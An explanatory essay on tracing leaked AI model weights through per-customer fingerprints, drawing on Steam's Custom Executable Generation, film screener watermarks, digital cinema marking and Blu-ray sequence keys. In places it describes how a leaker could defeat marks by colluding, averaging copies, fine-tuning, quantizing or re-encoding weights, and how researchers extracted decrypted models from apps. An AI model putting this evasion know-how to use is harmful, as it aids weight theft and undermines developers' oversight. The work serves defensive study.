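# Could per-customer copies, as in Steam's copy protection, trace leaked AI model weights?

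## What tracing a leaked model requires

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large model has billions of them, and together they hold nearly everything the model has learned. They are stored in ordinary files, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model where the developer can't monitor it. Most users don't have access to the weights and instead send questions to the developer's servers, which return only the answers. But developers do give weights to other organisations, and copies occasionally leak. When that happens, the developer wants to know where the leaked copy came from.

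One way to trace a leak might be to make every copy different. In March 2009, Valve, the company behind the game store Steam, announced Custom Executable Generation, a feature that makes a unique program file of a game for each user. An AI developer could in principle send out per-customer copies too, each differing from every other recipient's in its encryption, its contents or both.

A leak of weights is hard to undo. According to the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights still needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fill. RAND cited an estimate that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words of text), and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

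### Who receives weights

Some recipients are customers who try a model before its release. In January 2024, an employee of one such customer posted a model from the French company Mistral online, as Xu, Yue and colleagues recount in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025).

Some customers cannot let their data leave their own buildings, so the model has to be installed on their premises. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research for the US government, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Ordinary companies can now buy on-premises installations too. In December 2026 Amazon's cloud division began to offer Anthropic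 and OpenAI models inside customers' own data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on hardware that customers buy, including machines with no connection to any outside network.

A hosting company sometimes runs the model as a third party. Cirrascale, for example, rents out computing power and runs Gemini in its own data centres for companies and public bodies (Cirrascale, 2026).

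Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model's owner, the owner of the input data, and the service provider whose machines run the model. When these are three different organisations, a leak has one more possible source.

Finally, weights can ship inside devices. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) expect developers to license strong models for company servers, workstations and even personal devices, because newer designs use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Their example is gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights but runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

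None of this concerns models that a developer publishes for everyone. Once anybody can download the weights, there is no leaker to find.

### Whose model, which copy, who leaked it

If a file of weights turns up on a file-sharing site, the developer has to find out whose model it is, which copy it is, and who leaked that copy. People often confuse these three questions.

A developer may be able to show that a leaked model is theirs without having marked it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how its internal signals change from layer to layer, and the method still works after someone has retrained, compressed or reordered the weights. A developer can also plant an ownership mark that is the same in every copy. Neither method helps find the leaker, because every customer holds the same model. If anything, the less a method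 is affected by small changes to the weights, the worse it will be at telling customers' copies apart.

Finding out which copy leaked requires a recipient fingerprint, which is a mark that only one recipient's copy contains, and a record of who received each mark. Boneh and Shaw, in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, define fingerprinting as "uniquely marking and registering each copy of the data". Without the register, a developer could read the mark in a leaked copy but couldn't tell whose copy it was. *ZK-Trace* (2026) is a working example, built for stations that jointly train a model to detect interference with satellite navigation. The tracer decodes the mark in a leaked copy and compares it with a register of secret codes. With a single leaker, this identified the right station in all 100 trials per dataset with ten stations, and in all 400 with forty. The scheme also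 lets an outsider check the evidence, which matters because a developer who keeps the only list could otherwise blame any recipient.

Even a perfect match identifies only the customer whose copy leaked, and that customer may be a victim. Xu and colleagues list both cyberattacks and mishandling by employees as ways weights leak. Liu, Shin and Wang also consider thieves who reverse-engineer a service or exploit a weakness in the supply chain, though they still write of identifying "the responsible licensee". Finding the culprit requires delivery records, access logs and an ordinary investigation. If the developer has a thousand customers and twenty people at the identified company could open the file, the mark narrows the search to those twenty people, plus anyone at the developer who handled that copy before it shipped.

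Research papers tend to skip the last step, which is to establish whether the holder of the leaked copy is also the thief. *FedTracker* (2022) deals with federated learning, in which several data owners train a model together and each holds a copy. It formally defines proving that a model belongs to the group and tracing a stolen one as separate tasks. But its tracing procedure takes the suspicious model and everyone's fingerprints and outputs the malicious participant, as if the holder of a copy and the thief were always the same.

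A paper with "fingerprint" in its title may not be about finding leakers, because researchers use the word in different ways. Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues point out in *BlackCATT* (2026) that it traditionally meant a unique mark in each copy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, reserve it for traits that a model has without anyone planting them, and call planted marks "watermarks". Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both.

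### Encryption and marking

Marking makes the decrypted weights differ between customers, which helps trace a leaked copy. Encryption only controls who can open the file, so it doesn't help once the decrypted weights have leaked. A per-customer copy can be encrypted without being marked, or marked without being encrypted.

Say a developer encrypts one set of weights a thousand times, with a different key for each customer. The thousand encrypted files look nothing alike. Each customer then opens the file with the right key, and all thousand get exactly the same numbers. If one of them publishes those numbers, any of the thousand could have done it. A key unique to one customer leaves no trace in the decrypted weights unless the contents also differ. (A leaker who posted the encrypted file together with its key would give the copy away at once, but has no reason to do it like that.)

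Weights protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted before a processor can calculate with them. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, describes the same problem for customers' data, which ordinary encryption protects on disk and on its way across a network, but not while a model is processing it.

In the chipmaker NVIDIA's design for on-premises installations, the model arrives encrypted. A separate service releases the key only after checking proof from the customer's machine that nobody has tampered with its hardware or software. The weights are then readable only inside a protected area of memory. This may well prevent a leak. If it fails, though, the leaked weights will be unencrypted, and they will contain any marks the developer put into them but nothing from the key.

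### A thousand customers

Telling customers apart takes very little information. Ten bits, each a zero or a one, have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, enough for a developer to give each of 1,000 customers a different one. A million devices would need 20 bits. A model with 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits.

Looking up a copy can be just as easy. As long as the copies differ somewhere, the developer can run each one through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and keep a list of the thousand codes. When a file leaks, the developer checks its hash against the list. This identifies an unaltered copy, but files that differ by even one bit have unrelated hashes. A leaker can therefore prevent a match by slightly changing one of the model's 100 billion weights, with no noticeable effect on the model.

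Capacity, then, is the easy part. The mark has to survive, and it has to do so without making the model worse. Weights go through a good deal after delivery, much of it for innocent reasons:

| Change | What it does to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training of a finished model shifts them | A hospital trains a general model on its own medical notes |
| Pruning | Sets some of them to zero, to make the model smaller or faster | An engineer zeroes the fifth of the weights that matter least |
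| Quantization | Stores each one with fewer bits | A hobbyist rounds 16-bit weights to 4 bits to fit a home computer |
| Re-encoding | Rewrites them as different numbers, or in a different order, that compute the same function | A programmer swaps two units in a layer, along with all their connections, and every answer stays the same |

In their survey, Liu and colleagues class fine-tuning, pruning and quantization as ordinary changes to a model, and want separate tests against people who deliberately alter a model to remove or forge a mark. A leaker can also fine-tune, prune or quantize a model for either purpose.

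Tracing also depends on how the developer can examine the suspect model. White-box reading recovers a mark from the numbers in the weight file itself, such as a leaked copy the developer has downloaded. Black-box reading needs only a running model, such as a suspicious chatbot, to which the developer sends chosen questions and studies the answers. Researchers disagree about which to plan for. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues grant that white-box marks hold more information and are more reliable, but consider them often impractical, since whoever runs a stolen model is unlikely to open its weights to inspection. Liu, Shin and Wang put white-box reading first, because courts can order disclosure and a developer can buy a copy on the grey market. The right choice probably depends on the kind of leak. Anyone can inspect weights that someone has posted in public. If a competitor quietly runs the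 model behind a website, the developer may need black-box evidence to persuade a court to order the file handed over.

Two or more recipients can also collude, combining their copies to hide which of them leaked, for instance by averaging the weights. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 20 participants. The average of two copies classified images about as well as before, but the marks lost most of their effect. Averaging needs no training data and little computing power, and one dishonest participant can get two copies by posing as two people.

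Boneh and Shaw identified the underlying weakness, which is that recipients can find the mark by comparing their copies and seeing where they differ. For example, customers 613 and 614 have the binary numbers 1001100101 and 1001100110, which differ only in the last two bits. By mixing those bits, the two customers can produce 1001100100 or 1001100111, the numbers of customers 612 and 615. Codes that withstand collusion therefore have to be much longer than ten bits.

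Customer 612 would then be falsely accused of the leak. False accusations can also happen by chance, and the risk grows because the developer tests every customer. If the test wrongly matches an innocent customer one time in a thousand, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among 999 innocent customers is 1 − 0.999^999, or about 63%. To get that chance below 1%, the test must wrongly match only about one innocent customer in 100,000. *ZK-Trace* therefore applies its error limit of one in a thousand to the investigation as a whole. A stricter test misses more real leakers, especially when fine-tuning or quantization has already weakened the mark.

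## What Steam's unique executables did

Valve presented Custom Executable Generation (CEG) as a way to stop people copying games, not as a way to find out who had leaked one. It announced CEG on 24 March 2009 in *Suite of Services Expands With Customer [sic] Executable Generation (CEG), Support for DLC*. CEG was the main addition that day to Steamworks, a set of tools that Valve gives to game developers for free. Steam had 20 million accounts at the time.

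An executable is the file that a computer runs to start a program. A game's executable holds its instructions, while the pictures, sounds and levels are mostly in other files. Valve called CEG a customer-friendly approach to anti-piracy. It said CEG "makes unique copies of games for each user", who could then play on several machines with no limit on installations and without having to install root kits. Root kits are programs that hide deep inside an operating system, and some earlier copy protection had used them.

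Journalists reported bolder claims. Alexander (2009), in *Valve Unveils New Anti-Piracy, In-Game DLC Features To Steamworks*, quoted Valve as saying that its toolset now "makes DRM obsolete". DRM, or digital rights management, is software that restricts what buyers can do with their copies. The phrase does not appear in Steam's current archived copy of the press release. The technology site bit-tech wrote that a CEG game would be hard to copy because each copy was "distinctly identifiable to a specific user". That comes close to describing a recipient fingerprint, but the wording is bit-tech's, not Valve's. Bit-tech expected the unique copies to discourage copying, and didn't suggest that anyone would look up whose copy had leaked.

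### From purchase to play

The game's developer chose which file to make unique. In *Steam DRM and CEG*, a thread on the forum for the Unreal game engine, a developer describes marking the executable with a property called "customexec" in the script that uploads the game to Steam. The game had two executables, and the developer asked whether to mark one or both.

In rough outline, when a customer bought a game, Steam attached a licence to their account. When they downloaded it, Steam supplied an encrypted executable made for them, along with other files that were the same for everybody. They then logged in to Steam, which checked the account and unlocked the executable. After logging in once, they could also play offline.

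Valve's announcement leaves out how the executables differed. The best clue may be a patent that Valve owns, which its inventors filed in June 2008, nine months before the announcement. Cook and Otten (2013), in *Anti-piracy measures for a video game using hidden secrets*, never mention CEG, so the connection is a guess, but their design would produce a different program for practically every computer:

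1. The server sends the customer an incomplete game, which might show a menu but can't go any further.
2. It also sends a small program that hides "secrets" around the customer's computer. There are typically 1,000 to 10,000 of them, such as text files and settings. Some contain random numbers, and others contain something dull like the name of a game character.
3. The small program tells the server what it hid and where, and then deletes itself.
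4. The server builds the missing parts of the game using that list, adds code that checks for the secrets, and sends the result to the customer.
5. When the customer starts the game, the code looks for the secrets. If important ones are missing or altered, the game can refuse to run.

If a player moved a copy to another computer, the secrets hidden on the first one would be missing. The player might then have to log in again. The server could then hide new secrets and rebuild the game for the new machine, which would delay someone with a valid account by a few minutes.

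The game could also report a failed check to the server. Cook and Otten suggest including a user identifier, the computer's network address and the number of secrets that failed. The server could then warn the user or even remove the account. But the report describes the computer where the check failed, so if Alice gives her copy to Bob, it describes Bob's machine. To find Alice, Valve would have to work out whose copy Bob has. The list of secrets inside the game might well allow that, if Valve kept every list, but the inventors don't propose this use.

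They worry that an honest customer who regularly clears out old files may delete some of the secrets by accident and look like a pirate. For such a customer's computer, the server could allow more failed checks before it blocks the game.

### One copy per buyer, or one per computer

Public descriptions of CEG disagree about what each copy was tied to. Valve stressed that customers could use their games on many machines. Yashenkova (2016) writes in *Game Protection on Steam* that CEG bound a game to one computer's configuration. If the configuration changed, the user had to log in to Steam again and get updated files. Yashenkova was head of marketing at StarForce, which sells competing copy protection.

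Valve's statement is first-hand, while Yashenkova's is second-hand, although she cites Valve's documentation for part of it. The two are compatible if a customer could install a game anywhere but received a new executable on each machine. A player commenting on GamingOnLinux's *Valve adds support for games using CEG DRM through Steam Play Proton* (2021) described something similar, saying that the executables were signed for the current installation and that Steam downloaded them again whenever the player verified the game's files. In their patent, Cook and Otten also propose building the program for one device, but they point out that the secrets need not depend on hardware, so that customers can change their computers without trouble. If CEG followed the patent in this respect, Yashenkova overstated how tightly it bound a game to a machine.

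Whether Valve made one copy per buyer or one per computer would matter little for tracing, as long as it recorded which account received each copy. Neither Valve nor Yashenkova mentions such a record.

Valve may not have cared much about piracy. In PC Gamer's *We ask Gabe Newell about piracy, DRM and Episode Three*, an interview from when the game Portal 2 was in development, Valve president Gabe Newell said piracy of Steam games was so low that the company hardly spent any time on it. He was more worried about banning people by mistake. His colleague Erik Johnson said customers greatly valued being able to log in on any computer, and that a bad anti-piracy scheme would interfere with that.

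No public account of CEG from Valve, Yashenkova or the journalists who covered it mentions anyone tracing a leak with it. Valve could have traced one privately and closed the account, but Steam provides no evidence that tracing works. A player's comment in *Games with Valve's CEG DRM won't launch*, on Valve's GitHub bug tracker, indicates that people have also removed the protection from some games.

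### The wrapper that replaced it

Valve now offers developers simpler copy protection. Valve's *Steam DRM* describes a "wrapper", extra code around a game's executable that starts Steam and checks that the player owns the game. The developer sends the executable to Valve's server, which wraps it and sends it back. The developer then uploads the wrapped file to Steam with the rest of the game.

All this happens before anyone buys a copy. The developer has to repeat it for every new build, or version, of the game, but not for every customer. If a build sells a million copies, every buyer receives the same wrapped executable. If that file appeared on a file-sharing site, it could have come from any of them.

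Valve says the wrapper by itself is "not an anti-piracy solution". It protects only against "extremely casual piracy", such as copying all of a game's files to another computer, and a motivated attacker can easily remove it. Valve advises developers to give paying customers things that don't work on pirated copies, such as online multiplayer and achievements. Valve has not published a similar assessment of CEG.

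Steam also encrypts everything it delivers. According to Valve's *Uploading to Steam*, the system splits each file into chunks of about one megabyte, then compresses and encrypts them before they go to Valve's servers. The customer's computer decrypts them after the download. The encryption, too, happens once per build, so it protects a game on its way to the customer but doesn't make one customer's copy different from another's. Because the copies are the same, web caches, which are servers that store recently downloaded files, can speed up downloads by supplying the same chunks to the next customer.

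The wrapper has almost certainly superseded CEG for new games. Yashenkova reported in 2016 that Valve already described CEG in its documentation as superseded by "Steam Bind", whose description matches the wrapper. Valve no longer mentions CEG in its instructions for protecting a game, and its upload guide does not include "customexec" in the list of file properties. The methods in Valve's *User Authentication and Ownership* rely on the account, which has a unique 64-bit number, and don't need a unique file.

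Valve seems to have still been supplying CEG executables for older games in 2021. In October of that year, GamingOnLinux reported that Valve had just made its "older CEG DRM" work with Proton, its software for running Windows games on Linux. Valve would have had little reason to do this if it had stopped supplying those executables. The games included BioShock Infinite, Civilization V and Call of Duty: Black Ops. FEX-Emu, software that runs ordinary PC programs on other kinds of processor, has a wiki page, *Category:Valve CEG DRM*, that lists 21 entries under "Valve's classic DRM".

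Before the fix, CEG caused problems for paying customers. Players complained on GitHub that Mafia II, Hitman: Absolution and Sniper Elite V2 wouldn't start on Linux. In a comment under the GamingOnLinux article, a player of Aliens vs. Predator said the game started but crashed at particular moments, such as when switching on the first generator. Those crashes would fit a program with checks scattered through it, as in the patent, but an ordinary incompatibility could also cause them.

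Valve now says in *Steam Hardware and Proton* that it generally doesn't recommend DRM or anti-tampering software on any PC platform, because they can slow games down and use more disk space. This isn't quite consistent with its page on the wrapper, where it tells developers that they "can and should" combine the wrapper with other DRM.

### Executables and weights

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of CEG with per-customer copies of AI weights. The closest work is *Securing AI systems*, a brief set of public notes that discusses marking weights to attribute leaks. It doesn't mention Steam, and it dismisses some simple marks as easy to bypass.

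The biggest difference is that an executable can contain its own copy protection. A publisher can add instructions that check the user's account or look for hidden files, and stop the game if something is wrong. Weights contain no instructions, so they can't do this. A developer can ship a model with software that does the checking, but a thief who gets the decrypted weights can load them into different software. A file of weights therefore has no direct equivalent of the part of CEG that Valve advertised, which was making copies hard to use without permission. An AI developer could still make every copy different, but would have to use the differences to trace leaks, which Valve isn't known to have done.

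Which file is unique also matters. CEG made only the executable unique, and the rest of the game was the same for all buyers. A pirate gets little from a game's pictures and sounds without a program to run them. With AI, the weights are usually the valuable part because they cost so much to produce, while the software that runs them is often free and works with many models. If a developer copied Steam literally and personalised only the program that comes with the model, the stolen weights would be identical in every copy.

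Personalising the weights instead makes the unique part much larger. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Complete copies for a thousand customers would take up 200 terabytes, which a large company can easily store. Copies for a million devices would take up 200 petabytes, and the developer would lose the savings Steam gets from sending everyone the same chunks.

Small changes are also more likely to break a program than a model. If somebody alters a few instructions in an executable without understanding them, the program may crash, perhaps only hours into the game. This discourages careless tampering, but it also limits where a publisher can put a mark. A model usually keeps working after small changes to its weights, including routine fine-tuning and quantization, so the developer has far more places to put a mark and the leaker has far more freedom to disturb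 it. Honest customers may also disturb a mark when they quantize a model to save memory, but they rarely make comparable changes to a game's executable.

Steam could also rely on customers reconnecting to log in, download updates and play online, and Valve could send them a new executable when an old one stopped working. Some AI models run on machines with no outside network connection, so the developer can't do any of this. Stolen weights keep the same capabilities even after the developer releases a better model.

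An AI developer that installs models on customers' premises can usually identify its customers more easily than Valve could. Steam had millions of accounts, and an account name may not reveal much about the person behind it. The AI developer will usually have a signed contract with each customer and know exactly where the machines are. If it could read a mark in a leaked copy, it would at least know which customer to contact.

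## Industries that mark copies to trace leaks

Film studios, unlike Valve, mark copies to find out who leaked them. Every awards season they send voters copies of new films, called screeners, sometimes before the films are out on disc or even in cinemas. Pirates want screeners because the picture is much better than anything filmed from a cinema seat. In autumn 2003 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, made its members sign an agreement not to share them. According to the Associated Press article *Officials expel Academy member after 'screener' copies were shared*, the agreement also let studios encode each screener so that they could trace a pirated copy to the original recipient.

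### The Caridi case

Within months, the watermarks in seven Oscar-nominated films that had appeared on the internet led to tapes that studios had sent to one actor, Carmine Caridi, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2004). The film industry calls these marks watermarks, but they were recipient fingerprints, since each tape had its own. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004) describes how the watermark identifies an individual tape and investigators then link that tape to the person who received it.

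The watermark couldn't show what Caridi had done with the tapes, but he admitted to the FBI that he had sent them to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance near Chicago. Agents searched Sprague's home and seized copying equipment and hundreds of screeners, many already converted to DVD. They concluded that Caridi had been sending Sprague about 60 films a year for at least three years. The watermark was new that season, and the investigation took only a month, according to the FBI's *Homewood Man Arrested for Illegal Duplication and Distribution of Motion Pictures* (2004). So an arrangement that had apparently gone unnoticed for years ended soon after studios began using the marks.

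The mark also survived rough treatment. Caridi's copies were VHS tapes, which Sprague converted to digital files before they went online. (Warner Bros. later called them DVDs, but the court and the Justice Department both describe tapes.)

The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi (Day, *Academy ousts actor involved in 'screener' flap*). Prosecutors charged only Sprague, who pleaded guilty to one felony count of copyright infringement. Warner Bros. sued both men over *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River*. In *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (2004), Judge Wilson ordered Caridi to pay $300,000, the legal maximum for two films, plus $9,600 in lawyers' fees.

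Wilson's judgment doesn't mention the watermark. It relies on the agreement Caridi signed, the on-screen warnings, and the fact that he personally signed for *The Last Samurai* on about 18 December 2003. Caridi didn't respond to the lawsuit, so the court had to take Warner's account as true. Sprague pleaded guilty, so there was no criminal trial either. The case is good evidence that a mark can start an investigation, but no judge or jury had to decide how far to trust the mark. An AI developer might have a harder time if the customer it accused had good lawyers.

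Tracing the leak did not undo it. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) reported pirated discs in over 21 countries, all copied from Caridi's screener or from two camcorder recordings.

### Screeners that went astray

Weeks after the Caridi case broke, an investigator working with Sony bought a pirated DVD of *Big Fish* online for $20. A forensic firm matched its security markings to a studio tape addressed to Hanna Hertelendy, an 84-year-old actress, who said she didn't believe she had ever received it. Prosecutors charged a man she said she didn't know, and admitted they couldn't yet explain how he had got the tape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Felony Charges Filed in Piracy Probe*.

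Something similar happened in 2015, when Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* leaked four days before it opened. A watermark identified the leaked copy as the one meant for Andrew Kosove, co-head of a production company, but an office assistant had signed for it, according to The Next Web's *Pirated movie traced to Hollywood executive* (2015). Kosove said he had never seen the disc, according to TorrentFreak's *FBI Investigates Hollywood Ties to Pirated 'Hateful Eight' Screener*. Chew's *Pirates Apologize For Leaking Quentin Tarantino's New Film* (2015) reports that the group that uploaded the film said it got its copy "from a guy on the street".

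In both cases the marking seems to have worked perfectly, but the studio still didn't know who had leaked the film. Hertelendy and Kosove both said their copies had never reached them, whereas Caridi had signed for his himself and later confessed. If a developer sends weights to a large company and a contractor collects the drive, even a perfectly readable mark wouldn't show the developer who leaked them.

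Investigators can also trace a leak without a mark if few people had the file. In another case from early 2004, *The Passion of the Christ* leaked before its release. Investigators obtained the pirated copy from a newspaper, interviewed people connected with a website that had posted a clip, and traced the film to Lightning Dubbs, a company that had made copies for the producers. *Kill Bill: Vol. 1* had also leaked, and Lightning Dubbs was the only outside company that had copied it. Prosecutors charged three former employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Named in Federal Copyright Infringement Charges* (2004), the source for this account, does not mention a watermark. A developer with two or three on-premises customers might likewise learn more from its delivery records than from a mark, but a developer with a thousand could not.

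It's hard to tell how often the marks fail. Studios have much more reason to publicise a leak they have traced than one they couldn't, so a handful of news stories can't give a success rate. A year after the Caridi case, all five nominees for best picture were online, and the number of leaked screeners had gone up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-Oscar Piracy Is Escalating* (2005). Caridi's public disgrace clearly hadn't deterred everyone. But the rise doesn't prove that marks fail to deter people, because the Academy had dropped the unpopular agreement and some studios hadn't marked films that were already out on DVD.

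### Marking films in the cinema

A studio that marks tapes has to make a different tape for every voter. In 2004 Cinea, a division of Dolby, offered a system that avoided this. It encrypted the discs so that only Cinea's players could show them, and each player added its own watermark to the picture during playback. Cinea offered free players to every Academy member, but no studio agreed to use the system. Some executives worried that it would be too cumbersome for older members or inconvenient for those who traveled over the holidays. The players also arrived a month late.

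Cinemas were easier to convince because the studios write the rules for their equipment. The *Digital Cinema System Specification* from DCI, a consortium of the big Hollywood studios, requires a forensic marking system in every "media block", the secure unit that decrypts a film for the projector. All cinemas can receive the same encrypted film, and the media block marks it as it plays. For sound, the specification requires the mark at the earliest point after decryption, before the data leaves the unit.

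The same media block decrypts the film and marks it, so nobody should see an unmarked copy. But the studios have to trust the media block, because a thief who broke into it and took the film after decryption but before marking would have an unmarked copy.

The mark carries at least 35 bits:

| Part of the mark | Bits | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 | A new stamp every 15 minutes, which makes 4 × 24 × 366 = 35,136 stamps in a leap year |
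| Place | 19 | The serial number of the marking equipment, with 2^19 = 524,288 possible values |

There are about 150,000 cinema screens in the world, according to Cinepedia, so 19 bits are more than enough to give each one a different number. The serial number is a permanent part of the equipment, and the manufacturer must keep a database linking it to a particular unit. All 35 bits must appear in every five minutes of film, although an investigator may use up to 30 minutes of a recording to read them.

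If someone films the screen with a camcorder, the studio can use the mark to work out which screen it was and when, to within 15 minutes, but not who was filming. The media block also logs what it plays, and DCI expects investigators to combine the logs with the mark.

DCI requires the picture mark to survive collusion and many kinds of distortion, including resizing, cropping, compression, added noise, filtering, swapped frames, changes of colour and contrast, and repeated conversion between digital and analogue. The sound mark must survive echo, overdubbing, speed changes of up to 10%, and transmission by radio or infrared inside the cinema. Both marks must also be imperceptible to critical viewers and listeners.

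These are requirements for suppliers, and DCI doesn't report how well any product meets them. They do show why film is relatively well suited to marks. A pirate has to leave a film that people will want to watch, and every change on DCI's list either keeps the film recognisable or starts to ruin it, so a mark's designers know roughly what it has to withstand.

A thief who steals weights has to keep the model useful, but this is a looser limit than a film pirate faces, because nobody looks at the weights themselves. Re-encoding the weights can change most of their values without noticeably changing how the model behaves. A mark similar to one that survives everything on DCI's list could therefore fail in weights.

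Version 1.4 of the studios' digital cinema specification, released in July 2020, still includes forensic marking, according to Piracy Monitor's *Digital Cinema Specfication v1.4 includes anti-piracy guidelines*.

### Different keys for different scenes

A feature of Blu-ray and HD DVD, the two disc formats that competed to replace DVD, is probably the closest thing to a per-customer copy with its own key and its own contents. Both formats use an encryption system called AACS. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019) states that anyone who wants to build AACS into a product needs a licence from the organisation behind it. This gives that organisation control over the keys.

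A factory presses huge numbers of identical discs, so a studio can't give every buyer a different one. AACS gets around this with "sequence keys". The studio makes several variations of some segments of a film (Jin and Lotspiech, 2009, *Unified Broadcast Encryption System*). The variations look the same to a viewer, but an investigator can tell them apart. Every disc contains all the variations, each encrypted with a different key, but a player's keys open only one variation of each segment.

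A film with ten such segments and two variations of each has 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, but the disc needs room for only ten extra short clips. Player A might show the first variation of segment one and the second of segment two, while player B shows the reverse. If somebody copies the decrypted film and puts it online, investigators can check which variation appears in each segment to work out which keys decrypted the film, and so which players could have produced the copy.

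Unlike ordinary encryption, then, sequence keys leave evidence in the leaked film even after the encryption is gone.

There are far more than 1,024 players, so many can share a combination. One pirated film then only narrows the search to the players that share its combination. Investigators can narrow it further with more films if the pirate keeps using the same player and the groups differ from film to film. This identifies the player but not necessarily the pirate, since the buyer may have paid cash.

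The licensing body can at least act against the player. In the patent *Renewable traitor tracing* (2021), each receiver gets its sequence keys, preferably at manufacture, and every new film comes with a block of data that works with those keys. Once investigators identify a compromised set of keys, they can prepare the blocks for later films so that those keys are no longer useful. Films already released stay readable. This suits an industry that releases new films every week, but it would be less help to a developer whose one valuable model has already leaked.

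The early record of AACS was unimpressive. In January 2007 the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker observed that sequence keys didn't seem to matter yet. Soon afterwards someone using the name Arnezami published a key that could apparently decrypt every existing disc, according to CITP's *AACS*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre. If every player can derive the same key, publishing it doesn't reveal which player it came from.

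Tracing was also slow. An IBM report, *A unified broadcast encryption and traitor tracing system for clone attack*, claims that a redesign cut the time needed from tens of years to hours, and that a new version of AACS adopted it. The earlier design was therefore close to useless against some attacks. There seems to be no public case in which sequence keys led to a named leaker, as the screener marks did with Caridi.

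The general idea has outlasted the format war. *Sample Variants* describes a standard way to put alternative pieces of video in an encrypted file, where making more copies distinguishable requires more extra data. Streaming services can do something similar by sending each viewing session its own sequence of A and B versions.

Video suits this because a player can show either version of a scene after either version of the previous one. The parts of a neural network depend on each other much more closely. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so two versions of a layer are interchangeable only if the next layer can use the output of both.

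### Game builds before release

Game publishers send unfinished games to testers and reviewers, and footage leaks, a problem closer to leaked screeners than to ordinary piracy. In March 2024 Irdeto, which owns the copy protection brand Denuvo, launched TraceMark for Gaming, according to Advanced Television's *Denuvo by Irdeto unveils TraceMark for Gaming* (2024). TechSpot says it is intended for internal playtests, closed betas and press copies.

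Irdeto's *Forensic Gaming Watermarking* advertises invisible marks unique to each build or user. According to Irdeto's *Forensic Game Watermarking*, the game adds a fixed overlay to the picture during rendering, and a publisher can check leaked footage through a web portal. Irdeto says the overlay doesn't noticeably slow the game down. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Irdeto's sample customer is an unnamed publisher preparing a global launch, and the results it lists are benefits such as faster identification of sources. They don't include an actual leak or leaker.

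CEG changed the program file, while Irdeto describes TraceMark as marking what the program shows on screen. That makes sense if the publisher's main worry is a tester who posts a video. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a mark in the answers, which a developer could look for by black-box reading.

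## What encryption adds when the customer runs the model

A developer that didn't want to mark its weights could still encrypt them separately for each customer. This might prevent some leaks, and the developer would have a record of who received each key.

### From locked file to running model

The process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a key made for one customer and delivers the file.
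2. The customer's software sends the developer's server proof of a licence.
3. The server checks the licence, releases the key, and records the customer and the time.
4. The software decrypts the weights into the computer's memory.
5. The processor uses the decrypted weights to compute answers.

Until step 4, a thief who copies the file has nothing useful. After that, the decrypted weights are in the memory of a machine that the customer controls.

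Companies that sell models for phone apps already check licences in this way, as Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mind Your Weight(s)*. The face recognition company Face++ offered two licences. For $50,000 to $200,000 a year, an app company could use a model offline on any number of devices. A cheaper licence, at $10,000 for up to 10,000 authorisations, made each device contact the seller first, so only this licence let the seller count the devices.

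### Encrypted models in phone apps

The best survey evidence comes from phone apps. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that contained small models running on the phone itself. They judged whether a model was encrypted by how random its file looked, since encrypted data looks almost completely random. The models in 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no encryption. Of the apps with models, 26% of those from Google Play protected them, compared with 66% of those from the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

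They then tested whether encryption kept the models secret from someone running the app on their own phone with ordinary software analysis tools. They tried 82 apps, got the machine learning feature to run in 29, and recovered decrypted models from 18 of those. That is 62%, although the paper gives 66%. One loan app had encrypted its models more than once. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers favoured widely used models, and they couldn't test some apps for reasons such as not having a local bank account. App companies often buy the same models, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

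They also reported a finding more relevant to tracing: 81 apps contained the same encrypted file, a model that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. A different key for each customer would have produced different encrypted files, so the seller almost certainly sent every customer the same copy. This seems to have been common, as only 22% of the protected models were unique to one app.

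These figures are old, but later surveys give little reason to think that protection has become routine. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) applied the same randomness test to models from 23,466 Android apps and found only 520 encrypted models, which it gives as 0.25% of the total. Sun and colleagues' figure was about 35% when counted by model rather than by app. A fall that steep is hard to believe, and the two teams probably differed in which files they counted as models. Sun and colleagues deliberately looked for models with unusual file names, which a simpler search could miss.

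*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had obfuscated 10.63% of models in iPhone apps. Obfuscation disguises how a model is built, which makes it harder to understand but doesn't necessarily stop anyone from using it. In a small pilot, *THEMIS* (2025) tried the earlier recovery approach on encrypted models in real apps and succeeded with slightly more than half, not far below the 62% success rate of five years before.

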